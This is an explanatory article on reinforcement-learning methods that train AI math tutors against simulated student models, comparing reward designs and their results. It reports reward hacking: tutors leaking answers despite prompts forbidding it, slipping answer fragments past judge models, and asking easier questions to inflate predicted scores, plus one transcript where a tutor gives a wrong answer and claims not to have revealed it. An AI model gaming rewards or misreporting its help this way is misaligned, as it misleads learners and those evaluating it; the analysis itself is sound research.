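# Training AI tutors with language-model students as the source of reward

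## How a simulated student can supply a tutor's reward

An AI tutor is a language model that helps a learner through a problem in conversation. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards behaviour that earned higher rewards. For a tutor, the right reward is hard to define. Since 2025, several research groups have used a second language model, called a simulated student or simulator, to play the learner. The two models talk through a problem, the simulated student then takes a test, and the tutor's reward depends on the result.

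General-purpose chatbots already do a lot of tutoring. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) cites an estimate that learning and knowledge-seeking make up 30 to 40% of consumer ChatGPT conversations. But the usual training of these models favours answering over teaching, and *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons. Much of the text that a model first trains on pairs a question with its answer. Later training then rewards single replies for how helpful they seem to raters at that moment, which favours a full solution over a question to the learner whose use becomes clear only several turns later. The education researchers Koedinger and Aleven described the dilemma in the title in 2007: a student who gets too little help is stuck, but one who gets too much learns nothing because the tutor has done the work.

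*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in a Turkish high school. Some students practised mathematics with ChatGPT, others used a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and a third group had neither. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, the students with plain ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than the group with neither, but scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic. The students with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems, yet on the test the hints only removed most of the harm. These results are a reason to distrust any reward based only on how well students do while they have help.

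Asking learners how much they learned doesn't reliably show how much they did learn either. In the survey behind *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt that they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, medical students felt they learned more from the active sessions. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, found more knowledge and confidence after an active workshop but no better evaluations, though they studied only 39 students. So approval doesn't always track learning, and someone who trained a tutor on approval could not easily tell when it did.

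Ideally, a tutor's reward would depend on how well a real student later solves similar problems alone. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) concede in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* that a delayed test of this sort is the true measure of learning and that the reward for their system, which later work calls TutorRL, falls short of it.

Training a tutor takes more dialogues than real students could supply. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, needed 274 participants to compare three conditions once: no help, hints by human tutors and hints by ChatGPT. EDUARDO, the training method of Macina and colleagues, uses 256 dialogues in each training step and collects sixteen test answers after each dialogue. It runs about a hundred steps in 10 to 12 hours, or one every six or seven minutes,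 for a total of some 25,600 dialogues and 410,000 test answers. No school could provide students at that rate, and testing them a week after the lesson would delay every step by a week. Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, say they could not get access to students on the scale they needed. A full TutorRL run with simulated students costs about $400 in computing time.

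Simulated students are also easy to reset. The training algorithm depends on returning a student to its state before the conversation and trying a different opening question, which nobody can do with a human pupil who has already talked the problem through.

### The training loop

In outline, one pass goes like this:

1. A program picks a problem with a known answer. The simulated student has already tried the test problem several times without help, and the share of correct tries is its pre-test score.
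2. The tutor and the student write turns alternately. The tutor sees the problem and the conversation so far, and has to work out from the student's replies what the student has misunderstood. The dialogue ends when the tutor closes it or when it reaches a limit, 16 turns in TutorRL and 22 in EDUARDO.
3. The student takes the post-test, with all or part of the conversation still in its input. It answers the same question eight times in TutorRL and sixteen in EDUARDO, because a language model's answers vary from one draw to the next and a single try could only come out as right or wrong.
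4. A program checks the answers against the known solution. The share of correct ones is the post-dialogue solve rate, and its comparison with the pre-test gives the learning gain. The reward is one of these two numbers, usually with some deduction for bad teaching.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the tutor's weights, the numerical settings that determine what it writes. Then the loop begins again with new problems and a slightly different tutor.

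Researchers call the student frozen because its weights never change. It does not "learn" in the usual sense, since it retains nothing from one dialogue to the next. Its post-test answers can differ from its pre-test answers only because its input now includes the conversation, so the tutor can influence them only through what that conversation contains.

### From four rewards to one update

In reinforcement learning, the tutor is called a policy. Given the conversation so far, it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and samples from them to write its reply. It can therefore produce quite different dialogues from the same problem. Each complete dialogue is called a rollout. Training makes the text of some rollouts more probable and the text of others less probable, without giving the tutor correct replies to copy.

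To decide which, the algorithm needs a standard of comparison, since a solve rate of 0.6 may be a poor result on an easy problem and an excellent one on a hard problem. Older methods train a further network, the critic, to predict what reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in their DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, does without the critic and compares several attempts at the same problem with each other. TutorRL uses it with eight dialogues per problem, and EDUARDO uses a close relative with sixteen. The score of a dialogue relative to its group is its advantage. In the notation of *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), the advantage of dialogue *i* in a group of *G* is

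$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *r* stands for reward and std for the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards in the group spread.

In this made-up example, a group of four dialogues covers one problem. The student gives eight test answers after each dialogue, and the reward is simply the fraction that are correct.

| What the tutor does | Correct answers (of 8) | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
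|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a confusing hint | 1 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −1.34 |
| Asks a vague question | 3 | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.45 |
| Gets the student to find its own slip | 5 | 0.625 | +0.125 | +0.45 |
| States the answer | 7 | 0.875 | +0.375 | +1.34 |

The mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the average of the four squared differences from the mean (0.078), or about 0.28. Each advantage is the difference from the mean divided by 0.28. Some programs divide the sum of squares by three instead of four, which shrinks the two outer advantages to 1.16 in magnitude. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the factors that affect the estimate.

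The algorithm now raises the probability of everything the tutor wrote in the last two dialogues and lowers it for the first two, in proportion to the advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage. A pointless remark in a successful dialogue therefore gets as much credit as the question that helped the student understand. The hope is that over thousands of dialogues, pointless remarks appear about equally often in successful and unsuccessful ones, so that their credit cancels out. To keep a single update from changing the tutor too much, the algorithm clips large shifts in probability, and standard GRPO adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

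Under this formula, if all four dialogues earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the tutor learns nothing from problems that the student always solves or never solves. But a small difference in reward can produce a large advantage. Suppose the student gets 4, 4, 4 and 5 answers right. The last dialogue then has an advantage of 1.73, more than any in the table, because of one extra correct answer out of 32, which may well be luck. Using more test answers per dialogue makes such accidents rarer.

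Subtracting the pre-test score from the reward does not change the advantages. All dialogues in a group share the same pre-test score, so every reward and the group mean fall by the same amount. The pre-test is still needed to report whether the student improved, and it affects training when a method combines learning gains with a fixed penalty.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues leave the student's turns out of the update because another model wrote that part of the transcript. If the algorithm treated those turns as the tutor's own, a successful dialogue would make the tutor more likely to write what a confused student writes, including the mistakes. The tutor still receives the student's turns as input and responds to them, but the algorithm doesn't adjust the tutor's probability of producing them.

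In the last row of the table, the tutor that states the answer gets an advantage three times as large as the tutor that helps the student find its own slip, so the update pushes three times as hard towards telling. This is answer leakage, in which the tutor gives the student the solution, either outright or by leaving only a trivial step. The second form is harder to spot. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues show tutors that never state the result but break the problem down until only a question like "2+3=?" remains. Leakage can happen even when every part of the loop works as intended, because the student is tested with the tutor's words in its input and can raise the solve rate by copying them. TutorRL penalizes dialogues rejected by a judge model, which is a language model that reads the dialogue and accepts or rejects it. EDUARDO tests the student on a new problem and removes the tutor's words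 from the transcript.

### Partner or source of the reward

A simulated student can do two jobs in training, which are easy to confuse because both are called training with simulated students. It can act only as the tutor's conversation partner, while a judge model or a learned scoring model sets the reward from the dialogue. In *PEARL* (2026), for example, the simulator plays the learner, and a reward model scores the complete dialogue for correctness, teaching process and emotional support. Alternatively, the student's own answers can set the reward, as in the loop above.

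The second arrangement has also been used outside mathematics. In a chess experiment, *StudentSim* (2026) starts from a wrong move made by a real student. The tutor offers guidance, a frozen simulator proposes a revised move, and the reward depends on how much better the chess engine Stockfish rates the new move than the old one. A simulated student can also supply a signal without conversing. Scarlatos and colleagues take several candidate tutor replies at one point in a dialogue, then use a trained student model to predict which will lead to a correct next student turn and a judge model to rate their teaching quality. They then train the tutor to prefer the better candidates.

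Tio and colleagues describe the usual reward for tutors of single maths problems as some combination of solve-rate gains on simulated students and hand-written teaching criteria, and TutorRL fits that description. The student's roles as practice partner and source of reward are still worth distinguishing, because an unrealistic student does different damage in each. If it is only a partner, the tutor practises on the wrong situations, but a competent judge could still mark down bad teaching in them. If it also supplies the reward, training reinforces any remark that improves the simulator's answers, even one that would do nothing for a real twelve-year-old. Answers are attractive as a source of reward because they can be checked against a known solution without relying on opinion, whereas a judge model has biases that a tutor can learn to exploit.

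Everything after this rests on two assumptions. The first is that the simulator responds to teaching as people do. Its answers have to improve after the kinds of help that improve a person's answers, and stay wrong after the kinds that don't. A simulator can sound like a student, and even make a student's mistakes, without meeting this requirement. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls simulator quality a "gating assumption" for both training and evaluation, and reports that only 10 of the 88 studies it coded directly measured human learning. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate their framework with real students.

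The other assumption is that the tutor does not find ways to raise the score that work only on the simulator. This can fail even where the first assumption roughly holds, because a simulator may react much as people do to ordinary tutoring and still have a few peculiar weaknesses, and 25,600 dialogues give the tutor many chances to find them. A phrase that happens to get this particular model to answer correctly receives a positive advantage like any other, and the tutor will use it more. Macina and colleagues call a reward that depends on another agent's learning "gameable" and warn that training against one frozen student risks fitting the tutor to that student's specific failures.

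## Choosing who plays the student

The designer of such a training loop has to decide early what will play the student, and the options differ mainly in where the student's mistakes come from. A small language model makes mistakes because it can't solve the problem. A large one usually can, so the designer writes a persona prompt telling it to behave like, say, a distracted sixth-grader who is bad at maths. The designer can also replace the talking student with a predictor that reads the dialogue and outputs only the probability that the student's next reply will be correct, and some systems reduce the whole dialogue to a short list of numbers about the student. Finally, a designer who has records of real learners can fine-tune a model, continuing its training on those records until its answers resemble the learners'.

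People can also play the student. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) mentions that Google asked experts to role-play students, but finding enough experts to train a tutor is no easier than finding enough pupils.

### Predicting whether the next reply will be correct

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos and colleagues use a predictor called LLMKT. It is a language model trained for knowledge tracing, which means estimating from a learner's past answers which skills the learner has mastered. LLMKT takes in the dialogue up to the tutor's latest turn and a list of the skills that the tutor's question requires. It estimates the student's mastery of each skill and combines the estimates into one probability that the student will reply correctly.

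LLMKT's accuracy is decent, with an AUC of 0.76. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct reply than to a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scarlatos and colleagues call LLMKT's score highly accurate, but the model still ranks about one such pair in four the wrong way round. The test dialogues come from MathDial, a public collection in which crowd workers tutored GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model that played a student with a wrong solution to a word problem. The score therefore measures how well LLMKT predicts GPT-3.5, and we don't know how well it would predict a child.

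To train the tutor, the researchers took points in these dialogues where the tutor had to speak and collected four candidate turns for each. The human tutor had written one, and GPT-4o wrote another with the marking criteria in its prompt. The other two came from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which had only a generic instruction to act as a maths tutor. The method needs poor examples as well as good ones, so the 3B model was useful because it tutored badly.

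LLMKT then gave each candidate a probability *y* that the student would reply correctly. GPT-4o checked the candidate against a rubric of six yes-or-no points: whether the turn is accurate, moves the student forward, pinpoints the error, offers a useful hint, withholds the final answer and encourages the student. It also gave an overall mark from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and used as the rubric score *r*. The combined score is

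$$s = \lambda y + (1 - \lambda)\, r$$

with λ set to 0.5 by default. If two candidates for the same turn differed by more than 0.1, the better one became the preferred member of a preference pair and the other the rejected member. The researchers threw out closer calls as noise.

Training had two stages. Llama 3.1 8B first learned to imitate 3,080 turns by GPT-4o. The researchers then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preference pairs, to 9,662 pairs. It minimizes this loss:

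$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(t^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(t^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t^l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is the problem and the dialogue so far, *t^w* is the preferred turn and *t^l* is the rejected one. π_θ is the tutor in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from the end of the first stage. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the tutor makes the preferred turn more probable than the frozen copy does, or the rejected turn less probable. A low β (0.1 here) lets the tutor move further from the copy. The method needs little compute because the tutor holds no conversations during this process and the student supplies only one probability per candidate turn.

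On 588 test dialogues with 3,101 tutor turns, the results were as follows.

| Tutor | Predicted probability of a correct reply | Overall rubric mark (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors in MathDial | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the criteria | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with the criteria | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to imitate the human tutors | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to imitate GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
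| The same model after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

Many of the human tutors simply asked the student to try again, and some got frustrated. This helps explain why they, and a model that imitates them, score badly on a rubric that rewards hints and encouragement.

The increase from 0.47 to 0.65 is large, but LLMKT supplied both the training signal and the test score, and GPT-4o marked both the candidates in training and the tutors in the test. The table therefore shows only that DPO raised the two scores it was meant to raise.

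How it raised the first one is more interesting. In one test problem, Chloe buys strawberries at 50 dollars a dozen and sells them at 30 dollars per half dozen, and the student mistakes the 60 dollars of sales for profit. The human tutor reminded the student that the strawberries cost money and said to try again. LLMKT put the chance of a correct reply at 0.33. GPT-4o worked out the profit per half dozen itself and asked for the total, for a probability of 0.59. The DPO tutor asked what 50 divided by 2 is, and got 0.84. (If the rubric marks of 4, 10 and 10 are divided by ten, the combined scores come to about 0.37, 0.80 and 0.92, far enough apart for each comparison to make a preference pair.)

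Scarlatos and colleagues count it as a strength that the trained tutor sets concrete tasks that students can manage, most of which take more than simple arithmetic. That may well be good teaching, but LLMKT predicts success on whatever the tutor has just asked, so the tutor can raise its score by asking something easier. Asking for half of 50 is close to leaking the answer. The rubric limits this to some extent. As expected, when the researchers varied λ between 0 and 1, putting more weight on the predictor generally improved the predicted replies but lowered the rubric marks.

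They also asked two university students to rank 50 tutor turns from ten dialogues by how likely each was to lead to a correct reply. The DPO tutor's average rank was 1.75 out of three, better than GPT-4o's 2.13 and the human tutors' 2.12, and the differences were statistically significant. But the two judges hardly agreed with each other. Their rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and LLMKT's agreement with them averaged 0.08. If people can't agree on which turn would lead a student to the right answer, it is hard to tell whether the predictor is right. No real student took part at any stage, which Scarlatos and colleagues call the most significant limitation of their work.

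### Reducing the dialogue to a student state

A tutor that plans only one reply ahead has an incentive to ask easy questions. In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) instead want the tutor to get the student to solve the problem alone by the end of the conversation, even if it takes a few turns to find out what the student knows.

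Training a language model on whole conversations is expensive, so this method instead trains a small network to choose the tutor's next action. After each student reply, Claude 3 Sonnet, a model by Anthropic, answers a list of questions about the dialogue, such as whether the student has gone off topic, is frustrated, has written down an equation or has made a mistake in the latest turn. The answers, some counts and the output of two classifiers that measure mathematical content form a list of 25 numbers called the student state. The network uses this list to choose whether the tutor should instruct, encourage, ask a question or bring a distracted student back to the problem. Claude 3 Sonnet then writes the tutor's turn.

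The network learns from stored dialogues. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote 3,000 of them, playing both tutor and student, all about a single exam problem on average speed. A dialogue earns +1 when the student gives the correct answer and −1 if that hasn't happened after 20 turns. From these outcomes the method estimates *Q(s, a)*, the total reward to expect after action *a* in student state *s*, by making the estimates agree with each other from one turn to the next:

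$$Q(s_n, a_n) \approx r_n + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{n+1}, a)$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, discounted by γ = 0.9. The discount makes quick success worth more. In the paper's formula for the value of a conversation, a correct answer on turn 5 counts for 0.59 and one on turn 15 for 0.21. Conservative Q-learning, the version that worked best, also keeps its value estimates low for actions that are rare in the stored dialogues, because the tutor can't try them during training.

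The researchers then looked for states where the estimates favoured a different action from the usual one, and had Claude 3 Sonnet write 2,500 more dialogues using that action. The share of successful dialogues rose from 74.6% in the original set to 82.8% in the enlarged one. Nam and colleagues read this as a sign that the estimates had found better actions, but the evidence is weak because the prompt for the extra dialogues told the model to keep writing until the student solved the problem.

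For the evaluation, a second copy of Claude 3 Sonnet played the student. Its prompt described a sixth-grader who is easily distracted, is not good at maths, and makes one particular mistake, drawn at random from a list of ten that a language model had also written. Each tutor held 300 conversations on the average-speed problem. The tutor trained with conservative Q-learning on the enlarged set had the highest success rate, clearly above that of a tutor that only had a good prompt.

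Some of the trained tutors' advantage over the baseline could come from telling the student the answer. The reward is meant to indicate that the student can solve the problem alone, but it checks only that the student states the right answer without sounding confused. The baseline tutor's prompt forbids giving the solution explicitly, but the trained tutors' prompt, as printed in the appendix, does not. It names the chosen action and shows five examples of it.

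The advantage also vanished on other problems. On seven word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics, with 300 conversations each, the success rates were:

| Tutor | Mean success rate | Standard deviation across problems |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning, enlarged set | 27.4% | 17.4 |
| Prompt only | 26.9% | 22.8 |
| Imitation of the 2,500 extra dialogues | 36.2% | 20.8 |

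The best of the three tutors copied the mix of actions in the extra dialogues and used "instruct" heavily, which Nam and colleagues acknowledge may be poor teaching. They conclude that their method does not yet learn a strategy that carries over to new problems. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, which appears to be a later version of this work, claims a 50% improvement over prompted tutors on GSM8K, again with simulated students.

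With compression, the small network can be trained without a graphics processor, and a designer can see the purpose of each of the tutor's turns. But two students with quite different misconceptions can end up with the same 25 numbers, since the state records that the student made a mistake but not which one. Nam and colleagues suspect that this loss explains why one of their imitating tutors did worse than the prompted tutor it imitated. Compression also still requires choosing who plays the student, a role Claude 3 Sonnet had in every training and test dialogue.

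### Own errors and role-played errors

Claude 3 Sonnet probably failed in nearly three quarters of those GSM8K conversations because its prompt told it to struggle, not because grade-school arithmetic was beyond it. The main alternative to a student that role-plays errors is one weak enough to make errors of its own.

The difference matters most when the student's answers set the reward. For example, a student might be asked for the average speed of a trip over two equal distances, one at 30 miles per hour and the other at 50. A common mistake is to average the two speeds and answer 40 instead of 37.5. A strong model with a persona prompt can work out 37.5 before the tutor writes anything, so whether it gives that answer after the tutor's third hint depends on whether it thinks a sixth-grader would have understood by then. The reward is then unintentionally closer to a judge model's rating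 of how convincing the tutoring looked than to a test result. A tutor trained on it may learn whatever makes the model stop pretending not to know the answer, which could be a clear explanation, a confident tone or a certain number of turns.

If the student really can't do the problem, a better score has to come from help in the conversation. Macina and colleagues therefore use Llama 3.1 8B, with no persona prompt, as EDUARDO's student. They add that the tutor can't lower such a student's starting score, because the pre-test comes before the dialogue. They argue that students prompted to act confused make "performative errors" and learn unnaturally well, citing Zhang and colleagues (2026) but reporting no comparison of their own. Adak and colleagues list fake confusion among the recurring hazards of simulation, alongside competence leakage, in which a simulated student shows knowledge it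 should lack under its assigned profile.

This is a good argument for using the student model's own errors as a source of reward, and the errors it makes because it can't solve a problem are at least real. But the argument doesn't show whether children make the same errors. Macina and colleagues concede that a language model has no working memory, no emotions and none of the misconceptions that children have as they develop.

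*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) measured part of the gap. The researchers gave ten models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, 3,202 multiple-choice questions for which they knew how many students had chosen each option. About a quarter of the questions were in mathematics. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49 to 59% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so picking one at random would give 33%. When the researchers instead scored the text of each option without showing the model the other options, the range fell to 39 to 44%. Llama 3.1 8B's figures were 51% with the first method and 43% with the second. The second figure may be more relevant to tutoring, where students usually get no list of options.

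Real students don't all make the most common mistake either. In an example that Liu and colleagues use to explain their scoring, the three wrong options attract 30, 20 and 15% of students, so a randomly chosen student who gets the question wrong picks the most common wrong answer only 46% of the time. When a model's errors match the most common wrong answer 51% of the time, the rest may therefore still resemble students' errors. A better guide is the correlation between how probable the model finds each wrong option and how many students choose it. This is only 0.28 to 0.37 for models with at least 7 billion parameters, and 0.13 to 0.18 with the options scored separately, so the models have learned something, but not much, about which wrong answers tempt students.

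A small model's errors in conversation may also be less consistent than a child's, which a multiple-choice test can't show. A child who averages the two speeds will often do it again on the next problem, because that is how the child thinks averages work. A small model that answers 40 on one try may answer 37.5 on the next, and the tutor learns only from problems with such mixed results. Part of what the tutor learns to correct may therefore be closer to carelessness than to misunderstanding, and asking the student to check its work could help it more than it would help a child.

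Relying on a model's own errors also limits the choice of problems. In the same multiple-choice test, the smallest model got 1,781 questions wrong and the largest 435. To train a tutor for easy material, a designer needs a student weak enough to get it wrong, and such a model may also be bad at following an explanation. A persona prompt avoids this and lets the designer pick the mistake. A teacher could write the list of ten mistakes from experience, so that the student would at least start from an error that real pupils make. This is a serious advantage for practice and for testing whether a tutor can diagnose a given misconception. For the reward, the model's own errors still seem better, because the wrong kind of mistake does less harm there than a student who already knows the answer.

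### Learning from real students' records

Fine-tuning on learner records is the obvious way to get a model that makes real learners' mistakes and doesn't merely act them out, but the records are hard to get. *StudentSim* trains a separate simulator for each learner and estimates that gathering enough records takes months to years per person. Older learner models, fitted to long series of answers, often predict behaviour well but cannot process a tutor's explanation. *PEARL* tries a less demanding way to make its simulated student realistic, by separating what the student knows from how it decides to respond.

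More detail about the learner doesn't guarantee a more faithful simulated student. Adak and colleagues note that profiles, answer histories and ability scores each constrain a different part of the simulation, and that only a comparison with real learners can show what is still wrong. They also warn that a simulator may rank problems by difficulty well enough but be useless for judging a tutor that teaches by asking questions. The best choice therefore depends on what the simulated student is for. The table below compares the options as sources of reward. Its last column is a judgement based on how each student works, because none of these studies compared all five on the same test.

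| Student | Cost | Realism of errors | Response to natural language | Ease of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small frozen model with its own errors | Low; needs no learner data | Real failures, but a model's; they overlap only partly with students' | Reads and answers freely, though a weak model may follow poorly | Considerable: it can copy answers, and the tutor can fit itself to one model's weaknesses |
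| Strong model with a persona prompt | No training, but every turn needs a large model | The designer picks the mistake; the model usually knows the right answer | Fluent, and probably too quick to learn | High: anything that makes the model drop the act counts as learning |
| Predictor of a correct reply | Very low once trained | Makes no errors itself; depends on the dialogues used to train and test it | Takes in the tutor's words but writes nothing | High: easier questions raise the score |
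| Low-dimensional student state | Very low for training the tutor; a language model has to fill in the state | Records that a mistake occurred, not which one | Only as far as the features capture it | Few tactics to exploit with four actions, but it inherits the flaws of the student behind the dialogues |
| Model fine-tuned on learner records | High, mostly for collecting the records | Potentially the best | Good if the records include reactions to help | Uncertain: better data removes some flaws, but the student is still one fixed model |

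## Rewarding the student's score on the tutored problem

TutorRL tests a small frozen student model, which makes its own errors, on the problem it has just discussed with the tutor. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues presented the system at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025 and released the code as PedagogicalRL. The tutor is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the student is Llama 3.1 8B.

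The researchers took 10,000 training problems from BigMath, a large collection of mathematics problems with checkable answers. They kept only problems that the student solved in 1 to 60% of its unaided tries, so that it needed help but had some chance of success. For most of these, the rate was between 1 and 10%. About a third of the problems come from Chinese school mathematics, some 1,600 from competition forums and olympiads, and only 100 from the grade-school set GSM8K. Without help, the student gets roughly a quarter of the answers right. The tutor gets 66% right and receives no solution in its prompt, so it will sometimes teach problems it can't solve.

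For each problem, either the student opens with an attempt or the tutor speaks first. The choice is random, and all eight dialogues about the problem share it so that they can be compared fairly. The student's prompt states that the model may or may not know how to solve the problem, should let the teacher guide it, and will be tested afterward. It doesn't include an instruction to make mistakes. The tutor's prompt forbids revealing the answer at any point.

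The test prompt asks the student for a full, self-contained solution. But the conversation is still in the student's input, so the student can copy a solution from it. A training run covers about a fifth of the problems and produces about 16,000 dialogues and 128,000 test answers.

### The reward and its two judges

The reward for a dialogue is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

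Here *r*_sol is the post-dialogue solve rate, between 0 and 1. The term *r*_ped is 1 if the judge models accept the dialogue and 0 if they reject it, and λ is the penalty for rejection. For an accepted dialogue the bracket is zero, so the reward is the solve rate. For a rejected dialogue the reward is the solve rate minus λ, so the judges can lower the reward but never raise it.

One judge prompt checks for leakage, meaning that the tutor revealed too much too early. It rules out giving the full answer at the start, revealing all key steps in a single message, and walking through the whole solution without involving the student. The other prompt is supposed to measure helpfulness, though most of it concerns style. It rules out long messages, tutors who talk more than the student, switches of language, unnatural exchanges, and messages that break off. Neither prompt covers whether the tutor's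 mathematics is right, so only the student's score rewards the tutor for being correct.

The reward also includes a few smaller terms for the dialogue's length and format. The tutor gains 0.1 for ending a conversation before the turn limit, almost as much as for one more correct student answer out of eight. It loses 0.5 for a reply that overruns the length limit, as much as it gains from four correct answers. In some runs the tutor also writes planning notes before it speaks, and it gains or loses points depending on whether it formats them properly.

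### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the tutor tells the student the solution in one dialogue, and the student then solves the problem 90% of the time. In another, the tutor guides the student, who then solves it 50% of the time. The judges reject the first dialogue and accept the second. With λ = 0, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.5, so training favours telling. With λ = 0.75, the first reward falls to 0.15 and the second stays at 0.5, so training favours guiding. The rewards are equal at λ = 0.4, the difference between the solve rates.

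The tutor still gets a higher reward for telling the student the solution whenever this raises the solve rate by more than λ. With λ at 0.75, this can happen on a hard problem, where guidance might bring the student's solve rate to only 0.1 while the solution would bring it to 0.9. Since most of the training problems are hard, this setting allows a good deal of telling. That may be acceptable, because a teacher can reasonably explain the solution to a pupil who is getting nowhere. But the formula can't distinguish cases where the student needed the explanation from cases where the tutor guided badly.

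Once λ reaches 1, telling can't earn more than guiding. Ignoring the small terms, a rejected dialogue earns at most zero and an accepted one earns at least zero. Raising λ further doesn't change which of the two earns more, but it does change the advantages, since these depend on the rewards of the whole group. A third dialogue, in which the tutor guides so vaguely that the solve rate is only 0.25, shows this. The numbers are again made up.

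| Dialogue | Solve rate | Judges | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.75 | Advantage at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the solution | 0.90 | Reject | +1.31 | −1.02 | −1.38 |
| Guides well | 0.50 | Accept | −0.19 | +1.36 | +0.96 |
| Guides vaguely | 0.25 | Accept | −1.12 | −0.34 | +0.42 |

Training makes vague guidance less likely at λ = 0.75 but more likely at λ = 1.5, because the rejected dialogue then pulls the group's average down to 0.05. A heavy penalty can therefore teach the tutor to avoid rejection even when that makes its teaching worse. The effect fades once the judges accept nearly every dialogue, because the penalty then rarely affects the comparison.

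### What the tutor learned at each setting

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues ran the main evaluation on 500 other problems from the same sources. They detected leakage with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from a different family than the judge used in training, so that a tutor that had only learned to pass the training judge's checks would not automatically score well.

| Tutor | Increase in solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues with leakage |
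|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The second row gives the results when the tutor is rewarded only for the student's score. The tutor's prompt still forbade revealing the answer, but training led the tutor to reveal it in nine out of ten dialogues. In one of these, the task is to add up all the solutions of an equation. The tutor greets the student, proposes working through the problem together, and then solves every case in its first message.

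Even so, telling the student the answer didn't work very well. The student averaged about 22% on the test problems before the dialogue, so an increase of 36.2 points brought it to only 58%, although the tutor had nearly always given it an answer. This is probably because the tutor itself solves only about two thirds of such problems. A tutor that was better at mathematics could raise the score further by giving answers, and would presumably have a stronger incentive to do so. Two much larger models with no tutoring-specific training, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek V3, also produced large gains and often leaked answers.

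With λ = 0.75, the student's improvement falls by about 11 points and the tutor leaks in roughly one dialogue out of ten. This tutor leaks less than half as often as the untrained one and produces more than twice the gain. Raising λ to 1.5 halves leakage again and lowers the gain by another four points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the settings as tracing a Pareto frontier, along which one measure can improve only if the other gets worse.

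Across the values the researchers tried, leakage tends to fall as λ rises, but it doesn't fall steadily from one setting to the next. The arithmetic above gives one reason not to expect a steady fall, since raising λ past 1 no longer changes whether telling beats guiding. Chance probably matters too. The researchers warn that simulated dialogues add variance and can make training unstable, so small differences between neighbouring settings don't mean much.

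By contrast, LearnLM 2.0, from Google's family of models for tutoring, had the best teaching scores in the comparison and leaked very little, but it raised the student's solve rate by less than 7.6 points. The researchers suspect that it avoids leakage too strictly to help students who need more direct guidance. That's plausible, though their measure of help favours direct guidance, because the student takes the test on the same problem with the tutor's explanation still in view.

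### Answer fragments

When the penalty was small, the tutors often asked a series of tiny questions like "2+3=?", which are harder for the judges to block than an outright solution. The reward encourages this shortcut because the student's answers complete a solution in the conversation, which the student can then reproduce in the test. A tutor that reveals one step per message and asks for a little arithmetic after each arguably breaks none of the leakage judge's three explicit rules.

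The habit also appears at λ = 0.75, in a transcript that the paper presents as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone who wants to square a number presses the square-root key by mistake and gets 9, and the student must find what the answer should have been. The number was 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6561. The tutor begins well by asking what the 9 implies about the original number. After a muddled reply, it works out that the number must be 9² and asks the student to calculate that. The student says 81. The tutor then wrongly says that the correct answer would have been 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks for the answer. The student repeats 81, and the tutor congratulates it on working this out alone.

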